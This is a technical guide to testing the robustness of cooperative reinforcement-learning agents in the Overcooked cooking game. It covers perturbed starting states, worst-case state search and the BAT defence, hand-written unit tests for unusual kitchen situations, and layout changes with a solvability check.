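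In nine of the 18 tasks, the training settings affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did, so a fair comparison gives each method the same amount of tuning. One of the most effective changes was to save the model at the point in training where its combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience was highest. Part of this benefit is automatic, because the model is selected and judged on the same kinds of score. A tester who selects policies this way needs to compute the final scores on perturbations that weren't used in the selection.

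## Changing the starting state

The simplest perturbation changes only the starting state and keeps the same kitchen and partner. It can show whether a policy responds to its current situation, which a high return from one fixed start cannot show.

### Why a fixed start is a weak test

In a deterministic game, the same actions from the same starting state always lead to the same episode. If two excellent policies play 400 steps from a kitchen's standard start, two cooks could repeat the recorded actions without looking at the kitchen and earn the same return. An open-loop policy depends only on the step number, while a closed-loop policy takes the current state into account.

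In symbols, the next state in a deterministic game is a function of the present state and the two actions, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)$. With $s_0$ fixed, the actions alone determine every later state, so

$$\max_{\pi_1,\pi_2} J(\pi_1,\pi_2;s_0) \;=\; \max_{a^1_0,\,a^2_0,\,\dots,\,a^1_{H-1},\,a^2_{H-1}} \;\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t).$$

From a single start, the best return of any pair of policies equals the best return of any fixed list of actions. Even a perfect score from that start therefore does not prove that the policies react to anything.

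Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) made this argument in *SMACv2* about the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which each agent controls one unit in a small battle. They then trained open-loop agents, which could see only the step number and which unit they controlled. With MAPPO, a common algorithm, these agents did as well as agents with normal observations in some scenarios, and in some others they did worse but still won often. Counting agents trained with a second algorithm, QMIX, an open-loop agent learned a good policy in all but four scenarios. The replacement benchmark randomises the teams and their starting positions in each episode, and open-loop agents fail there. *OvercookedV2* likewise randomises where the cooks start and which way they face.

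The argument limits what we can conclude from a score, but trained policies may still respond to the state of the kitchen. Learning agents try random actions, so they encounter small departures from their routine and may learn to correct them. Changing the starting state tests how far that ability extends.

The lone cook in Cramped Room makes a useful comparison. This cook starts below the pot and serves ten soups in 399 steps, provided that each round after the first begins at the onion dispenser nearer the hatch. Now suppose the cook repeats exactly the same actions from a different start:

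| Change to the start | Effect on the fixed routine | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | The cook serves ten soups | 200 |
| The cook stands one cell further left | The dispenser blocks the first step, which puts the cook back in line with the routine | 200 |
| The cook stands one cell further right | The cook grabs at bare floor and empty counters for one round, then ends it in the usual cell by the hatch | 180 |
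| The pot already holds one onion | The third onion does not fit, so the cook holds it for the rest of the episode and can never take a dish | 0 |
| The cook already holds a dish | The cook never has a free hand for an onion | 0 |

A fixed sequence of actions keeps 90–100% of its return when the cook starts one cell to the side, so high retention after such a change is weak evidence of flexibility. The same sequence fails for the whole episode when the pot starts with an extra onion, even though the onion should save work. An easy control is to record both cooks' actions from the standard start and replay them from every changed start. If a policy earns no more than the replay, the test gives no evidence that the policy adapts.

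### What a tester can change

The starting state has five parts that a tester can change separately or together:

| Part | Possible values | What a change can test |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Any two different floor cells | Whether the cooks can begin work from elsewhere |
| Facing | Up, down, left or right | Whether a trivial difference upsets the policy |
| Held items | Nothing, an onion, a dish or a soup | Whether a cook can use or put down an item it did not fetch |
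| Counters | Nothing, an onion, a dish or a soup on each | Whether the cooks use stray objects, or at least work around them |
| Pots | Empty, partly filled, cooking or ready | Whether the cooks can take over a job in the middle |

A start is legal if the simulator accepts it, and reachable if the two cooks can get to it from the standard start by some sequence of actions. In Cramped Room, a start with an onion on the counter beside the pot is legal and reachable. A start with an onion on a corner counter is legal but not reachable, because no floor cell shares an edge with the corner. In Forced Coordination, a start with the two cooks in each other's rooms is also legal but not reachable, because neither cook can leave its room.

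If a policy fails from a state that can be reached from the standard start, a clumsy or merely different partner could cause the same failure in an ordinary game. The policy may never have met that state in training because neither its own habits nor those of its training partners led to it. A failure from an unreachable state shows that the policy does not generalise to that state, but this failure cannot occur in a game from the standard start. It therefore matters only if real episodes might begin there, as they would if the cooks could be assigned to either room.

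### Counting the starts in Cramped Room

Cramped Room is small enough to count by hand. In the code of Cooperative Cuisine, another cooking simulator, Schröder provides a script that converts Overcooked-AI's layout files, and the converted Cramped Room looks like this:

```
##U##
NA_AN
#___#
#P#$#
```

Here # is a counter, U the pot, N an onion dispenser, P the dish dispenser and $ the hatch. An underscore is open floor, and A is a floor cell where a cook normally starts. The kitchen has four underscores and two A cells, so a script that counts only underscores would miss two of the six floor cells. CoGrid's copy of the kitchen also has six floor cells, shown as blanks.

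The first cook can stand in any of six cells and the second in any of the remaining five, which gives 6 × 5 = 30 ordered placements. Each cook can face four ways, so there are 30 × 4 × 4 = 480 possible starting states without moving any objects.

Many of these 480 starts cannot arise from ordinary walking. A cook in the left column cannot turn to face right, because pressing "right" moves it out of the column unless its partner is in the way. By the same reasoning, a cook can have two facings in each of the four corner floor cells and three in each of the two middle ones, which gives 14 combinations of cell and facing instead of 24. Both cooks have one of these combinations in 14² − (4 × 2² + 2 × 3²) = 162 of the 480 starts, where the subtraction removes cases with both cooks in one cell. The other 318 either require a collision, in a version of the game that turns a blocked cook, or cannot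 occur at all.

The grid has nine counters, but the four in the corners are out of reach. Each of the other five can hold an onion, a dish or a soup, so there are 15 ways to add a single object. Combining these with the 480 placements and facings gives 7,200 more starts, or 7,680 in all. A tester could run a given pair of policies from every one of them.

A tester who goes beyond single changes has to sample, because there are too many combinations to test them all. In the smallest of the original kitchens, the five counters have 4⁵ = 1,024 possible contents and the cooks' hands have 16. The pot has 24 conditions: empty, one onion, two onions, 20 stages of cooking, and ready. Multiplying these by the 480 combinations of the cooks' positions and directions gives about 189 million legal starts. *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a count above 10¹² for the simplest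 layout in its own version of the game, which has only one cook but also moves the dispensers, pots and hatch.

### Three ways to draw starts

**Uniform drawing** gives every allowed position the same chance:

1. From the standard start, list the cells that each cook can walk to, with a separate list for each cook.
2. Draw one cell from each list, and draw again if both are the same.
3. Draw the facings and any held items, counter objects and pot contents.
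4. Check that the result is legal and save it, so that every policy plays the same starts.

The typical mistake is to use one list of floor cells for the whole kitchen. Forced Coordination shows the damage:

```
###U#
N_#AU
N_#_#
PA#_#
###$#
```

Each room has three floor cells, so there are again 30 ordered placements. In 12 of them, both cooks are in the same room, with either no pots or no ingredients. The return from these starts is zero whatever the policies do, so even a flawless team would appear to fail at 40% of starts. Another nine placements swap the cooks' rooms, so only nine are reachable.

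The same mistake is harder to notice in Asymmetric Advantages. Of the 182 placements, 84 put both cooks in one room, but either room has everything needed to make soup, so the team can still score. The tester may then blame the policy for a lower return that comes partly from crowding. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) avoids this by drawing each agent's starting position only from its own movement area.

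**Sampling from recorded play** favours situations that occur in games. The tester picks a step from a recorded game, loads the complete state, including the pots' timers, and resets the clock and score before the policies take over. Every start drawn this way is reachable. Because soup may already be cooking, a policy's return can be fairly compared with other policies' returns from the same starts, but not with returns from an empty kitchen.

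Recorded games contain far fewer independent starting states than recorded steps. *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games* (2022) used games by 76 pairs of people, with about eight pairs for training and eight for testing in each of the five kitchens. At roughly 1,200 steps per game, eight games contain about 9,600 states, but neighbouring states are almost identical and all of them come from eight pairs of people. The usual mistake is to treat them as 9,600 independent starts. It is better to pick a game first, then a few widely spaced steps from it, and to resample whole games when estimating uncertainty. States from human games or cross-play can also be used as starts in training, but the test states should then come from different games.

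Starting states taken from recordings of the tested policy playing with a copy of itself make an easy test, because the policy already handles most of those situations.

**Worst-case search** looks for starts that do the most harm:

1. Set a limit on how much the start may differ from the standard one.
2. Score many candidates, either by playing them or with a cheaper estimate.
3. Keep the few that look worst.
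4. Play those again and report only the new returns.

Skipping the last step is a common error when actions are random, because the lowest of a thousand noisy returns is low partly through bad luck. The result shows how badly the policy can do within the limit, but not how often it would do so.

A search can also find starts from which no pair of cooks could score. Suppose that all five usable counters in Cramped Room hold dishes, each cook holds another dish and the pot is empty. Neither cook can put its dish down or pick up an onion, so they can never make soup. Two cooks could reach this state from the standard start by fetching seven dishes, so even a reachable start can be an unfair test. Before counting a failure against a policy, the tester needs evidence that another policy or a planning program can score from the same start.

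### An attack on the starting state

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, combined random sampling with a worst-case search. They left the cooks in their normal starting positions and changed only the objects in the kitchen, using only arrangements that ordinary play could have produced. A unit change puts an onion or a dish on a reachable empty counter, or any number of onions in an empty pot. They measured a new start's distance from the standard one as the smallest number of unit changes needed to produce it, and allowed at most three.

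The study used six kitchens: Coordination Ring, Cross, Double Rings, Double Counters, Matrix and one abbreviated as Clear Div. Wang and Liu trained five self-play agents and five FCP agents for ten million steps each. The FCP pool contained four partners with three checkpoints each.

A single controller moved both cooks in these tests and only the starting state changed, so the losses cannot come from an unfamiliar partner's behavior or from a mismatch between separately learned conventions. The tests therefore isolate sensitivity to the starting state better than a cross-play test could. The cooks may still have blocked each other in unfamiliar situations, so the losses do not show that each cook would have failed alone.

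#### How the search works

Playing every candidate start takes time, so the attack estimates the harm from the policy's own network. It first records normal episodes and notes the action $a^*_t$ that the policy prefers at each step. For a change $\Delta$ to the state, it then computes

$$\text{estimated harm}(\Delta) = -\sum_t \frac{\partial \pi(a^*_t \mid s_t)}{\partial s_t} \cdot \Delta .$$

The derivative measures how the probability of the usual action responds to a small change in the network's input. If an onion on a certain counter would lower that probability by an estimated 0.3, from 0.9 to 0.6, that step adds 0.3 to the harm. The attack scores each unit change separately and combines the highest-scoring ones. It excludes changes that already occur often in the recorded episodes, on the assumption that unfamiliar objects do more damage.

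The estimate uses a slope measured at one point to predict the effect of adding a whole object to a counter, and it assumes that the object stays there throughout the episode. Because of these simplifications, the starting states it finds are harmful but not necessarily the worst available.

In a small kitchen, a tester could try every start with up to three unit changes. The original Coordination Ring has seven usable counters and two pots. If one, two and three onions in a pot count as different changes, there are 20 starts with one unit change, 177 with two and 910 with three, for a total of 1,107. One 800-step episode from each would take about 886,000 steps, less than a tenth of the steps used to train one agent. If the policy always takes its preferred action, this test would find the true worst of these starts.

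#### What the changes did to returns

Wang and Liu compared ten attack starts per agent with 40 random ones and played 100 games of 800 steps from each. The attack reduced the returns of both kinds of agent more than random changes did in all six kitchens. Attack starts designed for one agent also lowered the other agents' returns more than random starts did, but less than attack starts designed for those agents. Random starts lowered returns more when the researchers filtered out changes common in normal play, which supports the idea that poor state coverage is part of the problem.

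They then tested a defence called Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT). Reinforcement learning on harmful starts alone may not work, because an agent that earns no reward has nothing to learn from. BAT therefore begins with supervised learning, which trains the network to keep its old behaviour in normal states and to act in roughly the same way when extra objects are present. In the changed states, the training targets are softened versions of the old action probabilities, so that the network does not learn to ignore the objects. Reinforcement learning then continues for eight million steps from a mixture of the standard start, five attack starts and five random ones.

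Three comparisons help to explain the results. The first two columns below show self-play and FCP agents that received extra self-play training from the standard start, to match BAT's additional practice. RADIAL is an existing defence against tiny distortions of an agent's observations. "Varied starts" means ordinary reinforcement learning from the same mixture of starts as BAT. Each cell gives the mean return from the standard start, random changes and the attack, in that order:

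| Kitchen | Self-play | FCP | RADIAL | Varied starts | BAT + self-play | BAT + FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 342 / 88 / 37 | 366 / 235 / 121 | 274 / 139 / 103 | 312 / 240 / 221 | 373 / 270 / 197 | 457 / 390 / 309 |
| Cross | 400 / 36 / 5 | 399 / 76 / 19 | 288 / 48 / 51 | 392 / 173 / 91 | 460 / 279 / 196 | 460 / 334 / 206 |
| Double Rings | 325 / 54 / 39 | 328 / 45 / 38 | 205 / 44 / 15 | 304 / 176 / 154 | 373 / 190 / 138 | 354 / 219 / 179 |
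| Double Counters | 305 / 30 / 9 | 324 / 38 / 7 | 218 / 75 / 53 | 331 / 151 / 88 | 353 / 181 / 99 | 341 / 171 / 121 |
| Matrix | 321 / 47 / 11 | 308 / 17 / 1 | 202 / 40 / 15 | 331 / 173 / 106 | 336 / 209 / 108 | 352 / 179 / 58 |
| Clear Div. | 550 / 24 / 5 | 631 / 46 / 5 | 304 / 40 / 25 | 540 / 243 / 114 | 612 / 365 / 248 | 759 / 468 / 289 |

Random changes added at most three stray objects or part-filled pots, chosen without any knowledge of the agent. Self-play teams still kept only 4% to 26% of their return, even after eight million extra training steps from the standard start. The best BAT agents earned about four to twenty times as much as these teams under random changes in the same kitchens, so the changed starts did not themselves prevent higher returns.

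Training with varied partners protected FCP agents less than their reputation for robustness might suggest. In the first round of tests, before the extra training, Wang and Liu found FCP agents significantly more resistant than self-play agents. After the extra training, FCP kept a large advantage under random changes in Coordination Ring and a smaller one in Cross, but it did no better in Double Rings and worse in Matrix. The extra self-play may have reduced the benefit of the varied partners.

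Training from varied starts without the supervised stage helped much more, raising retention under random changes to between 44% and 77%. BAT with self-play earned more than this simpler method under random changes in every kitchen, and also from the standard start. Under the attack, however, it was clearly better only in Cross and Clear Div. In the other four kitchens, the differences were small relative to their standard errors, and the simpler method had the higher mean in two of them. Most of the protection against the attack in those four kitchens therefore seems to come from training with changed starts rather than from BAT's particular method.

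BAT's training and test starting states came from the same two sources, the attack and random sampling, and involved the same three kinds of change. Wang and Liu did not move or turn the cooks or put anything in their hands. An agent that has learned to cope with an onion on a counter might still fail when it starts an episode holding one.

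## Unit tests for unusual situations

A lower return from a changed starting state shows that a policy did badly, but not what it should have done. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, built the first systematic robustness test in Overcooked by deciding in advance what a sensible cook would do. They borrowed the unit test from software engineering, where a programmer specifies an unusual input and the output the program should give. In Overcooked, the input is an unusual situation in a kitchen, and the expected output is a particular action, such as putting down a useless onion. The published scores are for agents from 2021, so they are weak evidence of how current agents would do.

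### Why average return misses rare failures

A policy, like a program, can handle almost every input correctly and still fail on a few. Suppose a policy gets stuck in one game out of 1,000 and earns 200 in every other game. Its mean return is 199.8, and a tester who plays 100 games has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If the public then plays 100,000 games with it, it will get stuck in about 100 of them.

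Knott and colleagues argue that tests with people do not remove this problem. Many unusual situations are each too rare to appear in a study of reasonable size, but some will occur once enough people use the agent. People may also change how they play after they meet the agent, so earlier games are an imperfect guide to later ones. The researchers had tried pairing their agents with people, but the players differed so much that they would have needed a huge sample to tell a good agent from a bad one.

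### Why an unrestricted adversary is useless

A tester might instead train a partner to make the agent fail. This works in competitive games, where a good player can defend itself. In Overcooked, the hostile partner can simply stand at the serving hatch, so that no soup ever leaves the kitchen. In symbols, it solves

$$\min_{\pi'} J(\pi, \pi'; \rho_0),$$

and in a kitchen such as Cramped Room the answer is zero for every policy $\pi$, including a perfect one. The test cannot tell policies apart, and training against such a partner teaches an agent nothing.

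In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested an existing method that looks for different conventions by training agents to score well with their own partners and badly with other agents. In Cramped Room, its agents scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others. They got the low score by standing in front of the dish dispenser, so the low score did not reveal a difference in convention.

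Their remedy restricts the adversary to policies that would be the best possible choice with at least one partner:

$$\min_{\pi'} J(\pi, \pi'; \rho_0) \quad \text{such that} \quad \pi' \in \arg\max_{\tilde{\pi}} J(\pi'', \tilde{\pi}; \rho_0) \ \text{for some } \pi''.$$

A search under this restriction found an adversary that reduced a fixed self-play policy's score to 4.6, compared with 240 when the policy was paired with its own copy. The fixed policy always moved clockwise around its partner, while the adversary moved anticlockwise, which works equally well. Ordinary cross-play can miss such a weakness. *OvercookedV2* found almost no gap between the self-play and cross-play scores of its self-play agents in Cramped Room.

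Taken literally, the restriction still allows a partner that blocks the pot. Nobody can score with a cook who never leaves the only cell beside the pot, so every policy is a best response to that cook, including one that also blocks the pot. The training method probably avoids this because the adversary learns only from the reward it earns with a helper, and it earns none with a helper that blocks everything. The 4.6 also comes from a single fixed policy. Still, the result shows that an automatic search can find a fair partner that makes an agent fail. Knott and colleagues had no such method in 2021 and wrote their tests by hand.

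### How to write the tests

The procedure starts from situations rather than from returns:

1. List odd situations that could arise. A soup may be ready with nobody serving it, the counters may be full of stray objects, or the partner may be a beginner or have left the keyboard.
2. Turn each one into an exact starting state in which any person could see what the agent should do, and set a time limit for doing it.
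3. Make several versions that differ only in details that should not matter, such as where the cooks stand or which counter holds the dish.
4. Watch trained agents play, play with them oneself in strange ways, and write tests for any new weakness.

Ordinary software usually needs only one or two tests per situation, but a learned policy needs more because it may pick up a dish from one counter and ignore the same dish on another. Knott and colleagues average the score over several versions of each situation so that it does not depend on one lucky or unlucky arrangement.

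They sort the tests into three classes. In a state test, the right response is roughly the same whatever the partner does. In a partner test, the response depends on the partner, but the agent can choose it from what it sees at that moment. In a test of partner and memory, the agent has to watch the partner for several steps. Here is the published suite, slightly reworded:

| Class | Situation | Response that passes |
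|---|---|---|
| State | A finished soup lies on a counter | Pick it up and serve it |
| State | A dish or onion that the agent needs lies on a counter | Pick it up |
| State | The agent holds an object that it cannot use | Put it on a counter |
| State | The agent starts in an unlikely place | Carry on as usual |
| State | The counters hold an unusual number of objects | Carry on as usual |
| Partner | The partner blocks a dispenser, but a counter holds the same object | Take the object from the counter |
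| Partner | Both cooks hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put the object on a counter |
| Partner | The agent stands in the partner's way | Move |
| Partner and memory | The partner never moves | Take over the partner's jobs |
| Partner and memory | The partner moves at random | Take over the partner's jobs |

In one of the state tests, a pot needs an onion, and the partner already holds a dish. The agent is in the best position to fetch the onion, whatever the partner does next. In one of the partner tests, the partner carries a soup straight to the hatch and won't give way, so the agent has to step aside even if another route would have been quicker for the team. A memory test puts the partner in the ideal place to collect a finished soup and then keeps the partner still. The agent needs several steps to tell that the partner won't collect the soup, because the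 kitchen at any single moment would suggest leaving it to the partner.

### The 2021 experiment

Knott and colleagues developed the method on the original kitchens. Because the tests might have suited only those kitchens, they designed four new ones and wrote a new test suite for them. Bottleneck has a corridor one cook wide that both cooks use constantly. Room is large, open and fairly easy. In Center Objects, the quickest route for carrying things runs through the middle, which usually has space for only one cook. In Center Pots, the pots are easy to reach but stand in the way of everything else.

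Every agent learned with PPO and a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next and can therefore track what the partner has done. The researchers trained five seeds of each kind of agent until the reward had not improved for five million steps. During training, the agents played with one of two kinds of human model. The first was a behaviour clone, trained on 28 to 31 recorded games per kitchen. As in the 2019 experiments, the training clones and the test clones learned from separate sets of games.

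The other human model was a planning program, which the paper calls a Theory of Mind model. At each step, it lists the jobs that need doing, chooses one and picks a move towards it. Its parameters control how far ahead it plans, whether it takes its partner into account, and how often it pauses or makes a poor move. The model includes pauses because people cannot press a key at every step. When the researchers fitted the parameters to human games, the planner paused on about 60% of steps. Like the planning program in the 2019 experiments, it can choose a sensible job in any state.

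Each agent received two scores. The test score is the share of passes over 50 episodes of the unit tests. The validation reward is the agent's average return with 20 partners it had not met in training, ten clones and ten planners. Knott and colleagues included the validation reward to find out whether the tests revealed anything that an ordinary average would miss, not as a measure of robustness.

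### Checking that the tests are fair

A test that nothing can pass says nothing about the agent that fails it. The researchers therefore set the planner's parameters to make it as capable as possible and ran it through the suite. They also tested more human-like models, namely planners fitted to human games and the best clone for each kitchen:

| Model | State | Partner | Partner and memory | Validation reward |
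|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable planner | 86% | 95% | 75% | Not given |
| Planner fitted to human games | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |
| Best clone | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |

No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. The planner's results show that most of the tests are passable, so the tests do not account for the low scores.

The clone and the fitted planner are the clearest evidence that returns and tests measure different things. Their validation rewards differ by only six points, but the planner passed about four times as many state tests. A clone can play reasonably well when a game resembles the recorded ones but fail when a stray object lies on a counter.

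The planner's 75% on the memory tests is harder to interpret. This planner remembers nothing, except that it moves at random after being stuck for a while, and Knott and colleagues had expected it to do badly. They took the result as a sign that the tests capture generally reasonable behaviour. But it also means an agent can pass most of these tests without remembering anything about its partner, so a low score is weak evidence of poor memory. For example, a cook who always does the next useful job will take over from an idle partner without noticing that the partner is idle.

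The same team designed the planner and decided what counted as sensible, so the planner's behavior was likely to match their standard to some extent. Scores from people would have been a more independent check.

### What the training changes did

The researchers varied the starting states in training, the type of training partner and the number of partners. Their main method for varying the starts, "diverse starts", begins each training episode from a state sampled from a recorded human game. They had noticed that trained policies often failed when useless dishes lay on the counters. Their explanation was that once a policy has found a good routine, it has no incentive to explore anything else, so it never learns what to do outside that routine. Starting in the middle of human games forces the policy to practise in those other situations.

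These are the average results over the four kitchens:

| Change in training | Unit-test scores | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from human games | Rose in nearly every comparison | Stayed level or fell |
| 20 clones as partners instead of one | Rose | Rose |
| 20 planners as partners instead of one | Mostly stayed level or fell | Mostly stayed level or fell |
| One planner instead of one clone | State scores rose, but not with human starts; other scores stayed level or fell | Nearly the same |
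| Ten clones and ten planners instead of 20 clones | About the same | Rose |

#### Starts from human games

Training from varied starting states improved the unit test scores in all but one combination of test class and training partner. A researcher who looked only at validation reward would have concluded that the method had no effect or made the agents worse. Knott and colleagues compare this with image recognition, where training a classifier to resist adversarial images can make it less accurate on ordinary ones.

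Practice from unusual starts can reduce ordinary returns, but it is uncertain by how much and under which conditions. The full paper reports that validation reward stayed level for agents trained with clones and fell for those trained with planners. The shorter conference version by Knott and colleagues instead reports that it stayed level with one training partner and fell with 20. Center Pots was one exception among the kitchens, because human starts there lowered the partner scores of agents trained with planners. The BAT agents of Wang and Liu practised from unusual starts and improved from the standard start as well.

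#### More training partners

Training with all 20 clones improved both kinds of score, even though the clones learned from the same games and differed only in their random seeds. The planners differed far more from one another, but training with 20 of them did not help. Knott and colleagues suggest that so much variety made the learning problem too hard. As evidence, they trained a separate agent with each of the 20 planners in Counter Circuit and found that the results varied widely with the partner.

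This comparison changed more than the number of partners, however. The single planner had parameters fitted to human games, whereas the researchers chose the 20 planners' parameters by hand to make them varied. The population may have done worse because many of its members were poorer training partners. Two other results also make variety a less convincing explanation. All scores rose slowly as the researchers enlarged the planner population, up to 500. Planners with random parameters also produced better agents than the hand-chosen planners, though worse than those produced by a population of clones or a mixture. Neither result is conclusive, because the researchers did not measure how varied each population was.

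Validation reward can also overstate robustness. Agents trained with a mixed population of clones and planners earned more with the validation partners than agents trained with clones alone, but their unit-test scores were about the same. Half of the validation partners were planners, which only the agents trained with the mixed population had met before. The gain in reward also came entirely from Bottleneck.

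### What the tests leave out

Knott and colleagues discarded situations in which a sensible person might do more than one thing, so that the right response in each test was clear. In one test, the partner holds a dish and the pot needs an onion. If the partner's hands were empty, the agent could reasonably fetch either the onion or a dish, and the better choice would depend on what the partner does. Such situations were rare on their list, but they are the ones that need a convention, so the suite tests competence in strange states more thoroughly than it tests coordination. An agent could pass every state test and still collide with each new partner in Coordination Ring. They suggest that a future test could accept any of several reasonable responses.

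The authors also used their own judgement to define success. An agent that leaves a soup for a partner nearer the hatch might save time but fail a test that requires it to serve the soup. An agent can also fail by doing the right thing too slowly for the time limit, or pass by doing it once and then freezing. Because the score is an average, a situation with twelve versions can count for more than one with two. Even an agent with a perfect score has been tested only in situations that somebody thought of, which is why the authors expected the suite to keep growing.

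The tests were also limited because each agent took them in the kitchen where it had trained, so the four layouts were new only to the researchers. Knott and colleagues wrote that true robustness probably requires training in varied layouts. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (2025) later tested agents in unfamiliar kitchens with unfamiliar partners, and found that current methods failed to produce agents that generalise well to either.

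### How later work reused the suite

Ruhdorfer adapted the tests in a later master's thesis at the University of Stuttgart. The adapted suite has 15 tests in 112 versions, 54 for Asymmetric Advantages and 58 for Many Orders, a cramped kitchen with onions, tomatoes and several recipes. The thesis compares self-play with two methods that train an agent against a population. MEP adds a term to training that rewards variety among the partners, and HSP includes partners with strong habits of their own, such as only ever loading pots. The average pass rates, rounded to whole percentages, were:

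| Kitchen | Agent | State | Partner | Partner and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Random actions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Self-play | 27% | 35% | 34% |
| | MEP | 52% | 81% | 67% |
| | HSP | 45% | 76% | 77% |
| Many Orders | Random actions | 0% | 53% | 0% |
| | Self-play | 11% | 57% | 40% |
| | MEP | 6% | 53% | 0% |
| | HSP | 53% | 77% | 74% |

The table shows that agents trained with varied partners can pass most of the partner tests in a familiar kitchen, but their state scores are much lower. Some scores in the table are above 65%, a level no agent exceeded in 2021, but the kitchens and test versions are different, so the table does not measure progress since then.

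The random agent scored 53% in Many Orders, probably because only that kitchen has tests of getting out of the partner's way, and an agent that moves at random will soon leave any path. The MEP agent also scored 53% there. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the random agent did equally well and this MEP agent earned nothing when it played with a copy of itself.

The thesis gives another example of reward rising without a matching gain in robustness. Ruhdorfer added prediction tasks to self-play training, such as having the network predict the partner's next goal. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play return rose from 188 to 308. The state score stayed at about 27%, the partner score fell from 35% to 23%, and the memory score rose from 34% to 41%. The last two changes are small compared with the variation between seeds, so the safest conclusion is that a 64% increase in return brought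 no clear gain on the tests.

Small differences between methods also call for caution, because training the same method again can change a score by 10 or 15 points. The HSP scores in the table come from a model that the method's developers released. When Ruhdorfer trained a new HSP agent for Many Orders with a new population of partners, its state score was 38% instead of 53% and its memory score was 64% instead of 74%.

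### A worked example

A new test for Forced Coordination shows how to turn a concern into a pass criterion. In this kitchen, the left-hand cook passes every onion and dish to the right-hand cook across three dividing counters. A policy controlling the left-hand cook might learn to keep passing onions whatever happens, which could fill the counters and leave no room to pass a dish.

In a first draft of the start, both pots hold finished soup, each dividing counter holds an onion, and both cooks have empty hands. This draft is ambiguous. The agent on the left could clear a counter itself, or it could fetch a dish and wait for the partner to clear one. Giving the partner an onion to hold, and putting onions on the other two counters in its room, removes the ambiguity. The pots are full and the hatch takes only soup, so the partner can do nothing except walk about until the agent makes room:

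```
###U#
N_oHU
N_o_o
PRo_o
###$#
```

R is the agent, H is the partner, o is a counter with an onion on it, and each U is a pot of finished soup. As in the earlier diagrams, N stands for onions, P for dishes, $ for the hatch and # for an empty counter. This starting state is a fair test because a left-hand cook who passes too many onions could produce it in an ordinary game.

If the agent begins by facing down, the quickest solution takes eight steps. It turns right, takes the onion, turns down, puts the onion on the empty counter below, turns left, takes a dish, turns right and puts the dish on the cleared counter. From the other cells in the room, the job takes up to ten steps. The full test is then:

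| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Class | State, because the partner cannot help until the agent has cleared a counter |
| Partner | Stands still throughout |
| Versions | The agent in each of its three cells, facing left or right, with the partner in each of its three cells: 18 in all |
| Time limit | 40 steps, four times what the slowest version needs |
| Pass criterion | The agent puts a dish on a dividing counter within the limit |
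| Score | The share of passes over 50 episodes per version, or one episode per version if the policy never acts at random |

Two control runs precede the tests of trained policies. A planning program should pass all 18 versions, so a failure would point to a mistake in the test. An agent that acts at random should pass almost none, because passing requires four useful interactions in the right order.

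The tester should also record what the agent does when it fails. An agent that stands still holding a dish has responded to the need for one but cannot make room for it. An agent that takes an onion off a dividing counter and puts it straight back is probably repeating its usual routine of passing onions. To catch an agent that passes the test and then freezes, the tester can replace the stationary partner with the planning program after the agent puts down the dish, let the episode continue to 400 steps and count the soups.

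## Changing the kitchen layout

A layout change can be mild, such as mirroring the kitchen, or drastic, such as replacing it with one that shares only the rules. Testing the mild changes first helps, because a policy that fails in a mirrored kitchen will probably fail in a new one for the same reason.

### From a mirror image to a new kitchen

| Change | What stays the same | What a failure suggests |
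|---|---|---|
| Mirror or rotate the kitchen | Every distance, and every good plan apart from its directions | The policy learned particular directions or grid positions |
| Move one dispenser | The floor and most routes | The policy goes to where the dispenser used to be |
| Add or remove a counter or pot | The position of everything else | The policy depends on one route, handover point or pot |
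| Scatter all the objects along the known walls | The floor plan | The policy cannot put together a new sequence of trips |
| Generate a new kitchen | The rules | Any of these, or a kind of cooperation that training never required |

Mirroring is the cleanest test because the best possible return stays the same, provided that the tester also mirrors the starting positions. The tester can also check the code by flipping the policy's input back and swapping "left" and "right" in its output, which should restore the original return. Rotating the kitchen by 90 degrees is less clean because a kitchen five cells wide and four high becomes four wide and five high. Many networks accept only one input size, and padding the kitchen to fit is a further change.

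If the dish dispenser in Cramped Room moves one cell to the right, it faces the pot across the room, and a cook standing below the pot can fetch a dish in three steps instead of five. This makes the kitchen slightly easier, but a lone cook who repeats the old sequence of actions tries to pick up a dish from an empty counter and earns no reward.

A tester can scatter objects along known walls by copying the method that *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) uses to make training kitchens. The paper's generator takes the walls of one of the five original layouts, places the objects at random where the cooks can reach them, and rotates the result.

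A small change to a kitchen layout can affect cooperation more than a large one. Removing a single counter can make teamwork optional. Mirroring the layout changes almost every cell, but the agents still need to work together in the same way.

### Checking that the cooks can make soup

An edited or generated kitchen may be impossible, so every one needs a solvability check before any policy plays in it:

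1. For each cook, begin with its starting cell and keep adding neighbouring floor cells until there are no more to add.
2. For each cook, list the dispensers, pots, hatches and plain counters that share an edge with one of those cells.
3. Mark every plain counter that is on both lists as a handover counter.
4. If there is a handover counter, accept the kitchen when the two lists together include an onion dispenser, a dish dispenser, a pot and a hatch.
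5. If there is none, accept the kitchen only when one cook can reach an onion dispenser and a pot, and one cook (the same or the other) can reach that same pot, a dish dispenser and a hatch.

Simpler checks can accept unsolvable kitchens or reject solvable ones. A check that only requires some cook to reach each object would accept two sealed rooms with the onions in one and the pots in the other. A check that requires each cook to reach every object would reject Forced Coordination.

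Here is that kitchen with two edits. The first moves the dish dispenser across the divider, and the second removes the divider's middle counter. N stands for onions, P for dishes, U for a pot, $ for the hatch, and A for the cooks' starting cells:

```
Original    Dishes moved    Gap opened
###U#       ###U#           ###U#
N_#AU       N_#AU           N_#AU
N_#_#       N_#_#           N___#
PA#_#       #A#_P           PA#_#
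###$#       ###$#           ###$#
```

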